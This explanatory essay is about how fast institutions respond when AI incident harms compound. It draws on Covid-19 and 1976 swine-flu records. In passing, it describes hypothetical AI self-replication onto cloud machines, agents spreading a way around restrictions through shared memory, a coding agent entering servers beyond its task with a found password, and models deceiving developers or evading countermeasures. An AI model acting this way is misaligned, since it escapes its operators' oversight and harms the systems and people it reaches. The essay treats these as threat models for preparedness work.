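# Decision speed in AI incident response when harms compound rapidly

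## What is a fast-compounding AI incident, and why compare it with a pandemic?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Most incidents, such as a chatbot giving one person dangerous advice or a self-driving car hitting a cyclist, stay about the same size after somebody notices them. A few grow, and in a fast-compounding incident the harm grows in proportion to its current size, as an infection does, so each delay multiplies the damage. The time the harm takes to double is called its doubling time, and the final damage depends heavily on how many doublings pass before anyone acts.

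Governments faced this problem in early 2020 with Covid-19. Public inquiries have since documented what officials knew and when, and why some governments acted weeks later than others. No comparable record exists yet for AI. The pandemic record is therefore useful for studying how institutions lose time while a harm is doubling, although software differs from a virus in ways that change what a good response is.

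### Incidents, emergencies and crises

There is no settled definition of an AI incident, and much of the disagreement concerns near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the main definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes "near harm" events. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event only if it led to harm, and the European Union's AI Act mostly does the same for the "serious incidents" that companies must report. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if it results in death or injury. But it covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring,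 even if nobody has been hurt.

Defining an incident by the harm it has caused mostly affects record-keeping when the harm doesn't grow. It matters much more when the harm compounds, because acting is easiest while the harm is still too small to meet the definition. Public health has long had a way to handle this. World Health Organization rules require countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a short list of AI events, including the theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control over its system. Legal reporting deadlines also seem long for harms that compound. The AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death, but a harm that doubles every six hours grows 256-fold in two days. These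 deadlines only cover telling a regulator, and a company may act much sooner.

Nguyen's 2025 explainer for The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, distinguishes AI incidents from emergencies and crises. In everyday use, these are stages of increasing severity. An emergency is an incident that will do serious harm unless somebody acts at once, and a crisis is one that ordinary decision-making can no longer handle. Chatham House, a London research institute, says that power concentrates temporarily in a crisis, and a few officials or experts can bypass people who would normally have a veto. Decisions then come quickly unless others contest that authority, in which case the response stalls. Crises speed up the use of existing legal powers and procedures but rarely create new ones. A fast-compounding incident might pass through all three stages in one night, which would leave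 little time to invent a procedure.

### How harm compounds, and when it does not

The simplest way for an AI incident to compound is for the model to copy itself. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask governments to imagine an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. If each copy can rent or break into another machine and start another copy there, the number of copies grows much like the number of infected people in a pandemic.

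Stolen credentials can produce the same growth without any model moving, since a password or access token often gives access to a system that holds more of them. Gomez and colleagues include a near miss of this kind among the ten incidents they study. In under three minutes, security researchers obtained about 1.5 million access tokens from an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Little harm resulted, but an attacker could have used each token to reach other systems.

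Agents can also spread a discovery. Suppose many agents share a memory or a code repository, and one of them finds a way around a restriction and records it there. Every agent that reads the note can then do the same. An operator who watches only the number of running agents would miss this, because that number has not changed.

The case of many people using one model is trickier. Thousands of unconnected users had xAI's chatbot, Grok, make sexualised images of people who had not consented. The rate peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, according to Gomez and colleagues. If that rate stayed constant, each day's delay would add about 160,000 images. The harm compounds only while the images draw in new users who make more of them. When it does compound, waiting one more doubling time adds about as much damage as everything that came before.

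A slow response also adds to the growth. *Bending the Curve* (2026), which applies epidemiology to ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment), argues that when responders are short-staffed, infected machines can infect others for longer, so the same intrusion becomes more severe. It recommends patching and reducing exposure first when an attack spreads by itself through a shared weakness.

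Harms at the other end barely grow at all. Gomez and colleagues call them "standing conditions", and their main example comes from OpenAI, which reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That may well be more suffering than most fast incidents will ever cause. But there is no first hour in which to respond, and an alarm that went off whenever the harm was present would never stop. Gomez and colleagues suggest sounding it when the rate changes abnormally.

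A rise in reported AI incidents can mean that each use of a system has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have taken an interest, and these are hard to tell apart from outside. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate them in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, using "rapid expansion" only for incidents that increase faster than use of the system does. In their data on self-driving cars, reports lagged the events by 170 days on average. Records that late can help explain an expansion afterwards, but anyone who has to stop one needs the operator's own logs.

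### The five stages of response delay

Response delay is the time from the first observable sign of an incident to the first action that slows the harm. It has five parts, and an invented example shows how they add up. At six on a Friday evening, a software company's coding agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to enter a server outside its task. That server holds passwords to other servers, and the number the agent has entered doubles every three hours.

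| Stage | What has to happen | In the example | Hours taken | Servers entered by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person or monitor notices the sign | An alert goes off at midnight; the odd login had been in the records since six | 6 | 4 |
| Interpretation | Someone works out what the sign means | The engineer on call assumes a test has gone wrong, then finds the same password in use elsewhere | 3 | 8 |
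| Escalation | The warning reaches someone with the authority to act | The head of security is asleep and answers at six in the morning | 3 | 16 |
| Decision | That person chooses an action | Managers hesitate to cancel every password, because customers would lose service | 2 | 25 |
| Execution | Staff carry it out and the harm slows | Staff cancel the passwords | 1 | 32 |

Nobody in this example is especially slow. If the company had given the engineer permission beforehand to cancel passwords, the action would have taken effect at four in the morning, when about ten servers had been entered. This would have been a pre-authorised action for containment, which means stopping the spread before anyone understands the cause. A monitor that raised the alert after one hour instead of six would have had the same effect. With steady doubling, an hour saved is worth the same at any stage, so it makes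 sense to look for the hours that are easiest to save.

Real organisations lose time at each of these points. On detection, Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Experts whom The Future Society brought together in London in December 2025 found that AI incidents surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. In the resulting report, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), The Future Society warns that faster detection helps only if somebody can then intervene. In a case that Gomez and colleagues describe, OpenAI's internal systems flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting.

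Incident response became a higher research priority in 2026, as growing misuse and malfunction made it clear that prevention would not be enough, but work on the later stages still consists largely of frameworks and pilots. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches types of loss-of-control incident to proportionate responses, but it leaves out detection and verification and lists this among its main limitations. Mengesha and colleagues used scenarios to identify what a government would need to be able to do, and judged that in the vast majority of cases it could not use the ability in time without preparing beforehand. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities they rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. The team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The general finding is more believable: existing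 institutions cover part of the response to biological attacks and ordinary hacking, but little of the response to an AI system out of its developer's control.

### Where the pandemic comparison holds

Several writers have drawn the comparison. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, made the case at length in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*. Wasil criticized a 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, for telling agencies to test models for dangerous abilities without settling what the government should do if a test found one. Pandemic planners had already learned to prepare options, rehearse them and establish a chain of command. Abraham and colleagues take their methods from disease surveillance, and *Bending the Curve* applies methods from the same field to ransomware. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points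 out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents beside epidemics.

Fast-compounding AI incidents and pandemics both grow quickly, but the more important similarity may be that both can spread unseen. Influenza topped the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues recount that planners preparing for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would pass on Covid-19. An intruder using a genuine password is similarly hard to spot because the login looks ordinary to most monitors. In both cases, by the time anyone sees damage, the spread has gone further than the damage suggests.

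The countermeasures also cause harm. A lockdown closes schools and businesses whether or not the feared wave arrives, and shutting down a widely used model cuts off everyone who relies on it, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The people who order these measures usually have to decide with poor data. Abraham and colleagues note that during Covid-19, health agencies could not get precise figures in real time and instead used broad phases, such as acceleration and decline, each tied to a set of measures.

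### Where it fails

The clearest difference is the timescale. In the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had weeks to call meetings, commission models and change their minds. In an incident that moves through software, they may have hours or, as the Moltbook database showed, minutes. A committee that met twice a week was slow in March 2020, and some AI incidents would be over before it could act.

Unlike a virus, an AI system may have an owner who can switch it off. This is probably the most hopeful difference from a pandemic. A company can withdraw access to its model, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that companies have done this in comparatively minor cases. A firm that rents out computing power can also cut off the hardware a spreading system needs. But if the weights have been stolen or openly published, copies can run on machines the developer does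 not control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* predicts that a system running as many scattered copies would cross national borders almost as a matter of course.

A capable AI system, or a person directing one, might also work around countermeasures deliberately, whereas a virus changes only through mutation and selection. The system or person could notice that passwords are being cancelled and switch to new ones, so a measure that worked in the first hour may fail in the third.

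AI incidents can also differ from pandemics in how they spread geographically. Covid-19 reached countries one after another, so those it reached later could see what happened to the others. A company can release a model everywhere on the same day, with the same flaw in every copy. That seems to remove the advantage of being hit later, though perhaps not all of it, because knowledge of how to exploit the flaw may still spread from one place to the next.

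Wasil adds that scientists understand biological agents much better than frontier models, and that AI threats are more varied. Both points are reasons against copying any particular pandemic measure. They weaken the comparison between institutions less, because in both cases the same sort of officials must interpret a warning and decide how to respond, and they have the same reasons to wait.

### What a public inquiry can show

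A public inquiry is an official investigation that a government sets up, usually after a disaster, and hands to an independent chair, often a judge. In the UK, an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel witnesses to appear and organisations to hand over documents. It cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. It mostly collects documents from the time, such as minutes, emails and phone messages, and later testimony from witnesses, usually under oath.

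The documents are stronger evidence of speed than testimony because they are dated. If they show that an adviser wrote a warning nine days before a minister first saw it, escalation took nine days, even if the two remember it differently. Witnesses can explain the delay, but they speak years afterwards and have reputations to protect.

Hindsight distorts both. Investigators know which warning turned out to be true, but officials received it among others that came to nothing. Governments also seldom hold inquiries into emergencies that never happened, so there is much more evidence about acting too late than about acting early unnecessarily. Investigators can't rerun events with an earlier decision, so estimates of what it would have saved come from models.

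AI companies have their own form of inquiry, the post-mortem, in which staff reconstruct a failure, ideally without assigning blame. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* favours the blameless version because the people closest to the event then speak more honestly. A post-mortem can also appear within weeks, while an inquiry may take years. But the company decides what to publish, and outsiders can't force it to hand over internal emails.

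## What does a delay cost, and when is it worth waiting for more evidence?

How much harm a delay adds depends on how fast the harm is growing. If an inquiry finds that a warning took nine days to reach a minister, a harm doubling every three weeks would have grown by about a third in that time, and one doubling every three days would have grown eightfold. The same arithmetic helps with the harder problem of how sure someone should be before acting, since waiting for better evidence is also a delay.

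### The growth formula

Call the harm at the first moment when somebody could act H0, and the doubling time d. While growth is steady, the harm after a further time t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

and a delay of length D therefore multiplies the harm by 2^(D/d).

In March 2020, known Covid-19 cases in the United States were doubling about every three days, a figure used in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020). At that pace, a week's delay multiplies the harm by 2^(7/3), or about five. Modellers used a much more detailed version of this calculation to estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. An intrusion that doubles every six hours grows 16-fold if managers take a day to decide what to do. Harm that doubles every hour grows faster than either,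 but a half-hour delay multiplies it by only about 1.4, because the delay is half the doubling time.

The formula can work with incomplete data. If monitors detect only a tenth of the servers that an intruder has entered, the count is far too low, but the doubling time is still right as long as they keep detecting the same fraction. If detection improves, the count rises faster than the harm does, which makes the estimated doubling time too short.

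A late response can also make the countermeasure more expensive. In *Economic irreversibility in pandemic control processes*, Hondou (2020) proved this for a simple epidemic model by comparing two policies that start and finish with the same number of infected people. The first keeps infections level from day one, with each infected person infecting one other on average. The second lets infections grow and brings them back down later. If each person infects 1.5 others for ten days, it takes ten days at 0.5 to return to the starting level. Both policies average one new infection per person, but Hondou assumes that each further reduction costs more than the last, since closing workplaces is more expensive than handwashing. The ten lax days therefore save less than the ten strict days add, and more people are ill in the meantime. If every reduction cost the same, the measures would cost the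 same in total under both policies. Hondou also assumes that the epidemic is real, which officials are often unsure about.

### Why people underestimate growth

Most people intuitively picture steady doubling as something closer to a straight line, a mistake known as exponential growth bias. Psychologists have documented it since the 1970s. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review of the research, notes that even people with an advanced education in mathematics make this mistake.

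Lammers and colleagues ran three online experiments with American participants in the second half of March 2020, while cases were climbing steeply. In the first, people guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. On average, they underestimated the growth over that time by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low by the end, so they weren't simply playing the disease down.

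In another experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. The correct answer, after five doublings, was 32 times the starting figure. One group estimated only the final number. The other first estimated the number at four points along the way, three days apart, and its final estimates were 173% higher. This group was also more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. In the remaining experiment, a three-sentence reminder that cases kept doubling also raised support for distancing. The participants were paid volunteers answering a questionnaire, so the results may not apply to a minister or a head of security with a decision to make that night. Still, both groups in the estimation experiment had the same facts and differed only in how they worked through them.

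Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the error. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the participants who estimated case numbers expected other people to guess too low, yet they still showed the bias. The bias shrank when the experimenters described growth by its doubling time instead of a daily percentage. Security alerts could easily do the same. "Four servers at midnight, eight at three, 16 by six" describes the same growth as "up 26% an hour", but is probably much harder to ignore.

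### A rule for acting before certainty

So far we have assumed that the harm is certain, but most alarms are uncertain. An odd login may come from an intruder or from a badly configured test. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, w the time it would take to find out, and C the loss from a needless pause, measured in the same units as the harm.

Acting now is a mistake only if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Waiting is a mistake only if the alarm is real. In that case the harm grows from H0 to H0 × 2^(w/d) before anyone acts, and the expected cost of waiting is p times the difference. The cost of pausing a real incident drops out, because somebody has to pay it either way. It is therefore better to act now if

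p × H0 × (2^(w/d) − 1) > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as requiring that p be greater than C / (C + H0 × (2^(w/d) − 1)).

For example, suppose the harm so far is 1 (H0 = 1), a needless pause would do twice as much harm (C = 2), and the answer will take 24 hours.

| Doubling time | Extra harm from waiting 24 hours, if the alarm is real | Chance of a real alarm needed to justify acting now |
|---|---|---|
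| 7 days | 0.1 | 95% |
| 3 days | 0.26 | 88% |
| 1 day | 1 | 67% |
| 12 hours | 3 | 40% |
| 6 hours | 15 | 12% |

The rows differ only in how fast the harm grows, yet the confidence needed to justify a pause falls from near certainty to about 12%. The numbers are invented, so nobody should adopt 12% as a policy. But an organisation that requires the same confidence before every pause will act too soon when harm grows slowly or too late when it grows quickly.

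Early in an incident, responders can only guess the doubling time, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for acting. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be three hours or 12. Over a day, the harm would grow either 256-fold or fourfold, an average of 130-fold. Someone who used the average doubling time of seven and a half hours would expect only about ninefold growth. The average growth is so much higher because nearly all of it comes from the three-hour case.

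Doctors and weather forecasters have used similar rules for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, gave doctors two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests only in between.

In *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) consider an organiser who may have to cancel a Saturday event because of bad weather. Cancelling on Thursday is cheaper, but Friday's forecast will be better. They show that the organiser needs to know both Thursday's probability of bad weather and how much forecasts tend to change from one day to the next. When they tested their method on real temperature forecasts, it led to better decisions overall than simpler methods, though a simpler one sometimes did better.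 The rule above omits this complication by assuming that waiting removes all the uncertainty.

### What breaks the rule

Steady growth is the assumption most likely to fail. With a doubling time of one hour, the formula multiplies the harm nearly 17 million times in a day, but every real harm eventually runs out of targets. If the harm in this example could never exceed five times its present size, waiting would add at most four times its present size, and the 12% in the table would become 33%. The rule overstates the case for acting quickly whenever the wait covers many doublings and the harm's maximum size is small.

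It also assumes that the pause works. If the pause had only an even chance of stopping the harm, the 12% would become 21%. Timing also matters if a pause works only while it lasts. *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (2022) models a government that can impose only one 20-day lockdown. The best time to start was about day 24, and missing it by a week greatly increased the number of people eventually infected. Starting too early was about as bad as starting too late, because most of the population could still be infected after an early lockdown ended.

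Much of that result comes from setting the length in advance. *From Urban Mobility to Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) simulates several lockdown schedules for a first wave. The early lockdown reduced the epidemic most but also caused a larger loss of everyday activity. An AI company needs to find out whether its engineers can repair the fault during the pause. If they can't, the harm starts growing again when they switch the system back on.

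Sometimes waiting for more evidence doesn't help because nothing it could show would change the decision. A National Academies text on medical testing gives the example of a patient whose chance of disease is 98% if an exercise test comes back abnormal and 76% if it comes back normal. Many doctors would treat the patient in both cases, so the test is hardly worth doing. Waiting for more logs is equally unhelpful if no log entry could change what the managers do next. They can check this beforehand by naming the finding that would persuade them not to pause and the hour when they expect to have it. If they can't name one, they should decide now whether to pause.

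The rule also gives no way to put H0 and C in the same units. Weighing stolen passwords against a day's lost service for thousands of customers takes judgement, and the people doing it may disagree by a factor of ten.

### The value of keeping an option open

The best argument for waiting comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, pointed out that an irreversible step has a hidden drawback, because it removes the chance to use anything learned later.

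Suppose a government could dam a valley, and that from next year the dam would be worth 10. The untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 4 or 14, with equal chances, and the government will find out which before next year begins. The valley's average value is 9, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the dam now. A planner who waits can build it if the valley proves to be worth 4 and leave the valley alone if it proves to be worth 14. That gives 10 half the time and 14 the other half, an average of 12. Waiting is therefore worth 2, and the government should build at once only if having the dam a year earlier is worth more than that. In general, with A and B standing for the uncertain values of the two choices and E for an average over what might happen,

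option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

which is never negative. But it can be zero. Fisher (1997) stressed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision has this value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that society can't recover what it has spent on a countermeasure, which favours waiting, and can't undo some of the damage that builds up while it waits, which favours acting now. In one example, a pollution policy costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it today. But if ten years would reveal whether the pollution is very harmful or only mildly so, waiting is worth $87 million more than acting today. When Pindyck halves the rate at which the pollutant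 decays, so that the damage lasts longer, acting today is worth $162 million more than waiting.

The bar for acting should also be lower when the action can be reversed. On Pindyck's original figures, acting today is better than waiting if abandoning the policy in year ten would recover more than about three quarters of its cost. Staff can reissue cancelled passwords, but they can't undo the theft of model weights. In the act-or-wait rule, a step that staff can undo as soon as the answer arrives has a small C. If C for isolating a few servers were 0.2 instead of 2, the required chance at a six-hour doubling time would fall from 12% to a little over 1%. Stock exchanges accept many unnecessary halts for much the same reason, since their circuit breakers stop trading only briefly.

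Early action can also preserve options. *Counting the costs of COVID-19* (2020) criticised analyses of lockdown that gave no value to future treatments. Someone who avoided infection in spring might later get a vaccine or a better drug, and that chance had value even though nobody could be certain in 2020 that either would arrive.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In 1976 the US government acted quickly on thin evidence of a coming influenza pandemic, which never happened. In February, laboratories found an unfamiliar influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests indicated that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) is a first-hand account by David Sencer, who was director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health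 agency, and Donald Millar, who helped run the vaccination programme there.

One reason for the hurry was that manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. They would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point, and could not then have restarted production for several months. On 13 March Sencer's agency proposed making enough vaccine for the whole population, and President Gerald Ford announced the $137 million programme before the end of the month.

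No related case appeared outside Fort Dix. The vaccinations went ahead in the autumn and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. Federal officials suspended the programme on 16 December. In its weekly bulletin of 24 December, CDC counted 172 cases, 99 of them in vaccinated people. A nationwide search eventually found 1,098 cases from that autumn and winter, 532 of them in the recently vaccinated. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) put the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 extra cases. The Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *Swine flu of 1976* (2009) puts deaths from adverse reactions at about 30.

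The suspension was also based on incomplete evidence, but it proved much sounder. No swine flu was circulating, so pausing vaccination did almost no harm, and a modest suspicion was enough to justify it.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the affair for the next health secretary in 1978. In their chapter *Reflections*, they concluded that "in the absence of manifest danger, all-out action was a mistake". They accepted making vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus, but objected that Sencer had tied the decision to make it to the decision to use it. Manufacture had a deadline because of the eggs, but injecting people did not, and the government could have stored the vaccine until a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted officials to write down their assumptions and to answer a question one adviser had raised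 at the time, about what evidence would make them change course, and to what. Ford had announced the plan without conditions, so no one had to reconsider it when months passed without another case.

Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate. But they recall the fear that influenza would spread faster than anyone could organise injections, and they argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. The programme's pace gives this some support. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate 200 million would have taken more than 40 weeks. The most sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and finished the job within two months if the virus had reappeared. People do work faster against a visible threat, but two months sounds optimistic.

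The World Health Organization chose to wait and see. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes this choice to its member states' limited capacity to produce vaccine, so it is poor evidence of better judgement, even though it looks wise in retrospect. Preparing for a pandemic may still have been right, although none came. If officials act whenever the chance of disaster is 10%, their action will usually turn out to be unnecessary, even if 10% is the right threshold. Fineberg compared this to home insurance in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization. It is bad advice to tell someone not to buy it, even though that advice will turn out right in most years.

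### Alarm fatigue

Needless action can cause alarm fatigue, which C leaves out. People who have responded to several false alarms tend to respond less to the next one. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf when it next issued warnings about preventive medicine. According to a National Academies review, doctors and the public have wondered since 1976 whether each year's flu vaccine might cause Guillain-Barré syndrome too.

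Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to the hillside, so responding costs $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so an attack costs $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers would stop coming long before the false alarm rate got that high.

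In Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who obey a warning rises with the threshold for issuing one. If precautions cost 1% of the loss they prevent and users are perfectly obedient, the forecaster should warn at a probability of 1%. If users are somewhat impatient with false alarms, the best threshold can be about 30%, and using it instead of 1% can cut the average cost by more than half.

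The large savings occur only when confident forecasts are fairly common, so this result gives only limited support for keeping quiet about weak evidence of an AI incident. For rare events and very impatient users, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because such users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come in time for rare events. Roulston and Smith also assumed how false alarms affect obedience to warnings, and they describe the real relation as poorly understood.

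Some would prefer forecasters to publish the probability and leave the decision to each user. This suits farmers and event organisers, who know their own costs and have time to think. But an engineer who receives an alert marked "12%" at three in the morning still has to decide whether that is high enough to justify shutting something down, and is unlikely to judge this well.

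## Why did the UK act late in 2020?

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Heather Hallett, published its Module 2 report on how the UK's four governments made decisions during the pandemic. It found that the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast all did "too little, too late" in the spring of 2020, and that most of them repeated the mistake in the autumn. The autumn delay is useful to study because the virus was by then too familiar to be the excuse.

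### From the first warning to lockdown

Scientists began advising ministers early. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) held a precautionary first meeting on 22 January 2020, according to Hallett's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), the second volume of the Covid Inquiry's report. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had called the meeting. By the end of January the UK had confirmed its first few cases, and advisers knew that far more people in China were seriously ill than official figures showed. The Inquiry concludes that the threat should have been clear by then, in its executive summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

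Ministers and officials also had an estimate that the virus would infect up to 80% of the population in the "reasonable worst case". The Inquiry puts the fatality ratio of Covid-19 at 0.5 to 1%, which would have meant roughly 270,000 to 540,000 deaths in a country of about 67 million. Nobody knew the ratio so precisely in January, but the advice was clear that very many people would die. Ministers failed to appreciate that the worst case was becoming more likely.

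The Inquiry calls February "a lost month". Neither the Cabinet nor COBR, the committee that coordinates the UK government's response to a crisis, met during the mid-February school holiday. Ministers in Northern Ireland and Scotland were still discussing Covid-19 under "any other business" on 24 and 25 February, and the Welsh Cabinet had not discussed it before 25 February. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, first chaired a COBR meeting on Covid-19 on 2 March.

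On 3 March the government published an action plan to contain the virus by tracing and isolating infected people, then delay its spread with measures such as social distancing. The UK had 39 official cases, but containment had already failed. On 13 March the government advised anyone with symptoms to stay at home for at least seven days. By then SAGE had concluded that there were several times more cases than it had thought, with perhaps thousands of new ones a day. In models, hospitals ran out of room even if people isolated and kept their distance.

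Three days later the government advised whole households to quarantine if one member fell ill, and asked everyone to reduce contact with others. Schools, pubs and restaurants closed from 20 March. By 23 March SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days. London's intensive care units were on course to fill within ten days. Almost 300 people had died, more than 100 of them in the previous two days. Johnson announced a mandatory lockdown that day.

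### Detection: 39 cases

The UK had too few tests to know how far the virus had spread. Officials knew this, so they had reason to treat the count of 39 as a serious underestimate. Whether people without symptoms could spread the virus was uncertain in January, but officials planned as if such people could not, and therefore looked for the epidemic only among people who were visibly ill.

By mid-March the testing shortage had forced the four governments to stop testing in the community. This made the doubling time unreliable as well as the total, because the count now missed a different share of cases. The governments then had "no real understanding" of how far the virus had spread.

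### Interpretation: the wrong doubling time

SAGE's scientists also used a doubling time that was too long. One of them told the Inquiry that this was a major reason SAGE advised wider measures on 16 March rather than 10 March. The group had been "unaware of how widely seeded the virus was in the UK" and of how quickly cases were doubling (quoted on the blog julesandjames, 2023).

SAGE got its modelling advice from SPI-M, a group that combined the work of several university teams into a consensus. According to HuffPost UK's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy*, some of those teams calculated shorter, more realistic doubling times earlier, but the group never agreed on them. An influential report that Imperial College London published on 16 March still used a doubling time of more than five days.

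Over two weeks, a harm grows sevenfold if it doubles every five days and 25-fold if it doubles every three. Since the fastest plausible growth accounts for most of the expected harm, the minority estimate of three days deserved a lot of weight, even from people who thought it was probably wrong. A consensus process tends to discard such estimates, and SPI-M later changed how it averaged its models.

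Ministers had other reasons not to be alarmed. The Cabinet Office and the health department assured Johnson that the country's pandemic plans were robust, assurances the Inquiry calls misleading. The plans were mostly for influenza, and they assumed that a government could slow the spread of a virus but not stop it. Johnson was also optimistic that the threat would come to nothing, partly because of the UK's earlier experiences with infectious diseases, and this optimism looks like alarm fatigue.

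### Escalation: four governments and one alarm

All four governments in the UK treated Covid-19 as mainly a matter for health departments until late February. This kept it away from the people who could close schools or pay workers to stay at home. The Inquiry thinks that only a prime minister could have made the rest of government hurry, and that Johnson should have seen this sooner.

Health is a devolved responsibility, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own health ministers and chief medical officers. Any of the four governments could have noticed the danger, but the devolved ones relied on the UK government to lead, and when it was slow they were slow too. The UK government often did not want to hear from them. Arlene Foster, then Northern Ireland's first minister, told the Inquiry that she had no chance to speak at most joint meetings. Johnson chose not to chair meetings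 of the four nations' leaders, in part because he and Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, disliked each other.

The route from scientists to ministers became less clear in mid-March, when the government set up several new ministerial groups. Until then, SAGE had normally reported to COBR, which is suited to short emergencies. Vallance told the Inquiry that between March and May scientific advice still went directly into meetings at 10 Downing Street, but it was "less clear" how it reached the new groups. In May the government replaced them with a strategy committee, an operations committee and a taskforce, and advice and decisions became better coordinated. These changes don't explain the delay in February, when the old structure was intact but ministers barely used it. The government also had no formal arrangement for covering a prime minister's absence, according to the executive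 summary, and Johnson was in hospital in April.

### Decision: waiting for the right moment

In early March, SAGE was advising ministers to hold back restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak. Restrictions do social and economic damage, so it made sense to keep them short. Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also worried that people would stop complying if restrictions went on too long. If a country can sustain only one short lockdown, starting too early can be as bad as starting too late.

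But the Inquiry found that the idea that the public would tire of restrictions, known as "behavioural fatigue", had no basis in behavioural science. SAGE had a subgroup of behavioural scientists, and the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioural teams. Hallett describes this arrangement as fragmented, with a lack of accountability for advice on this and other subjects. As a result, nobody was clearly responsible for providing evidence for an assumption that helped decide the timing of the whole response.

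The government also never told its advisers clearly what it was trying to achieve. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* lists this as one of the main limits on the usefulness of SAGE's advice. The best date for a lockdown depends on the goal. A government that wants to keep hospitals from overflowing in one large wave might wait, while a government that wants as few infections as possible until a vaccine arrives should act at once. Scientists who don't know the goal, or which measures ministers would accept, have to guess or give cautious advice that fits several goals, so ministers who say they are following the science are following advice shaped partly by what they didn't tell the scientists.

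Many of the people involved wanted to be surer before doing something as drastic as a lockdown. The Inquiry's lessons include that "not making a decision is itself a decision not to act". The epidemic was growing by about a fifth every day in March 2020, so putting off a lockdown by a day did not keep things as they were, though it felt that way. In the ten days from 13 March, when the scientists' estimates changed, to 23 March, infections would have grown between six- and tenfold without the advisory measures, based on the doubling times SAGE later estimated.

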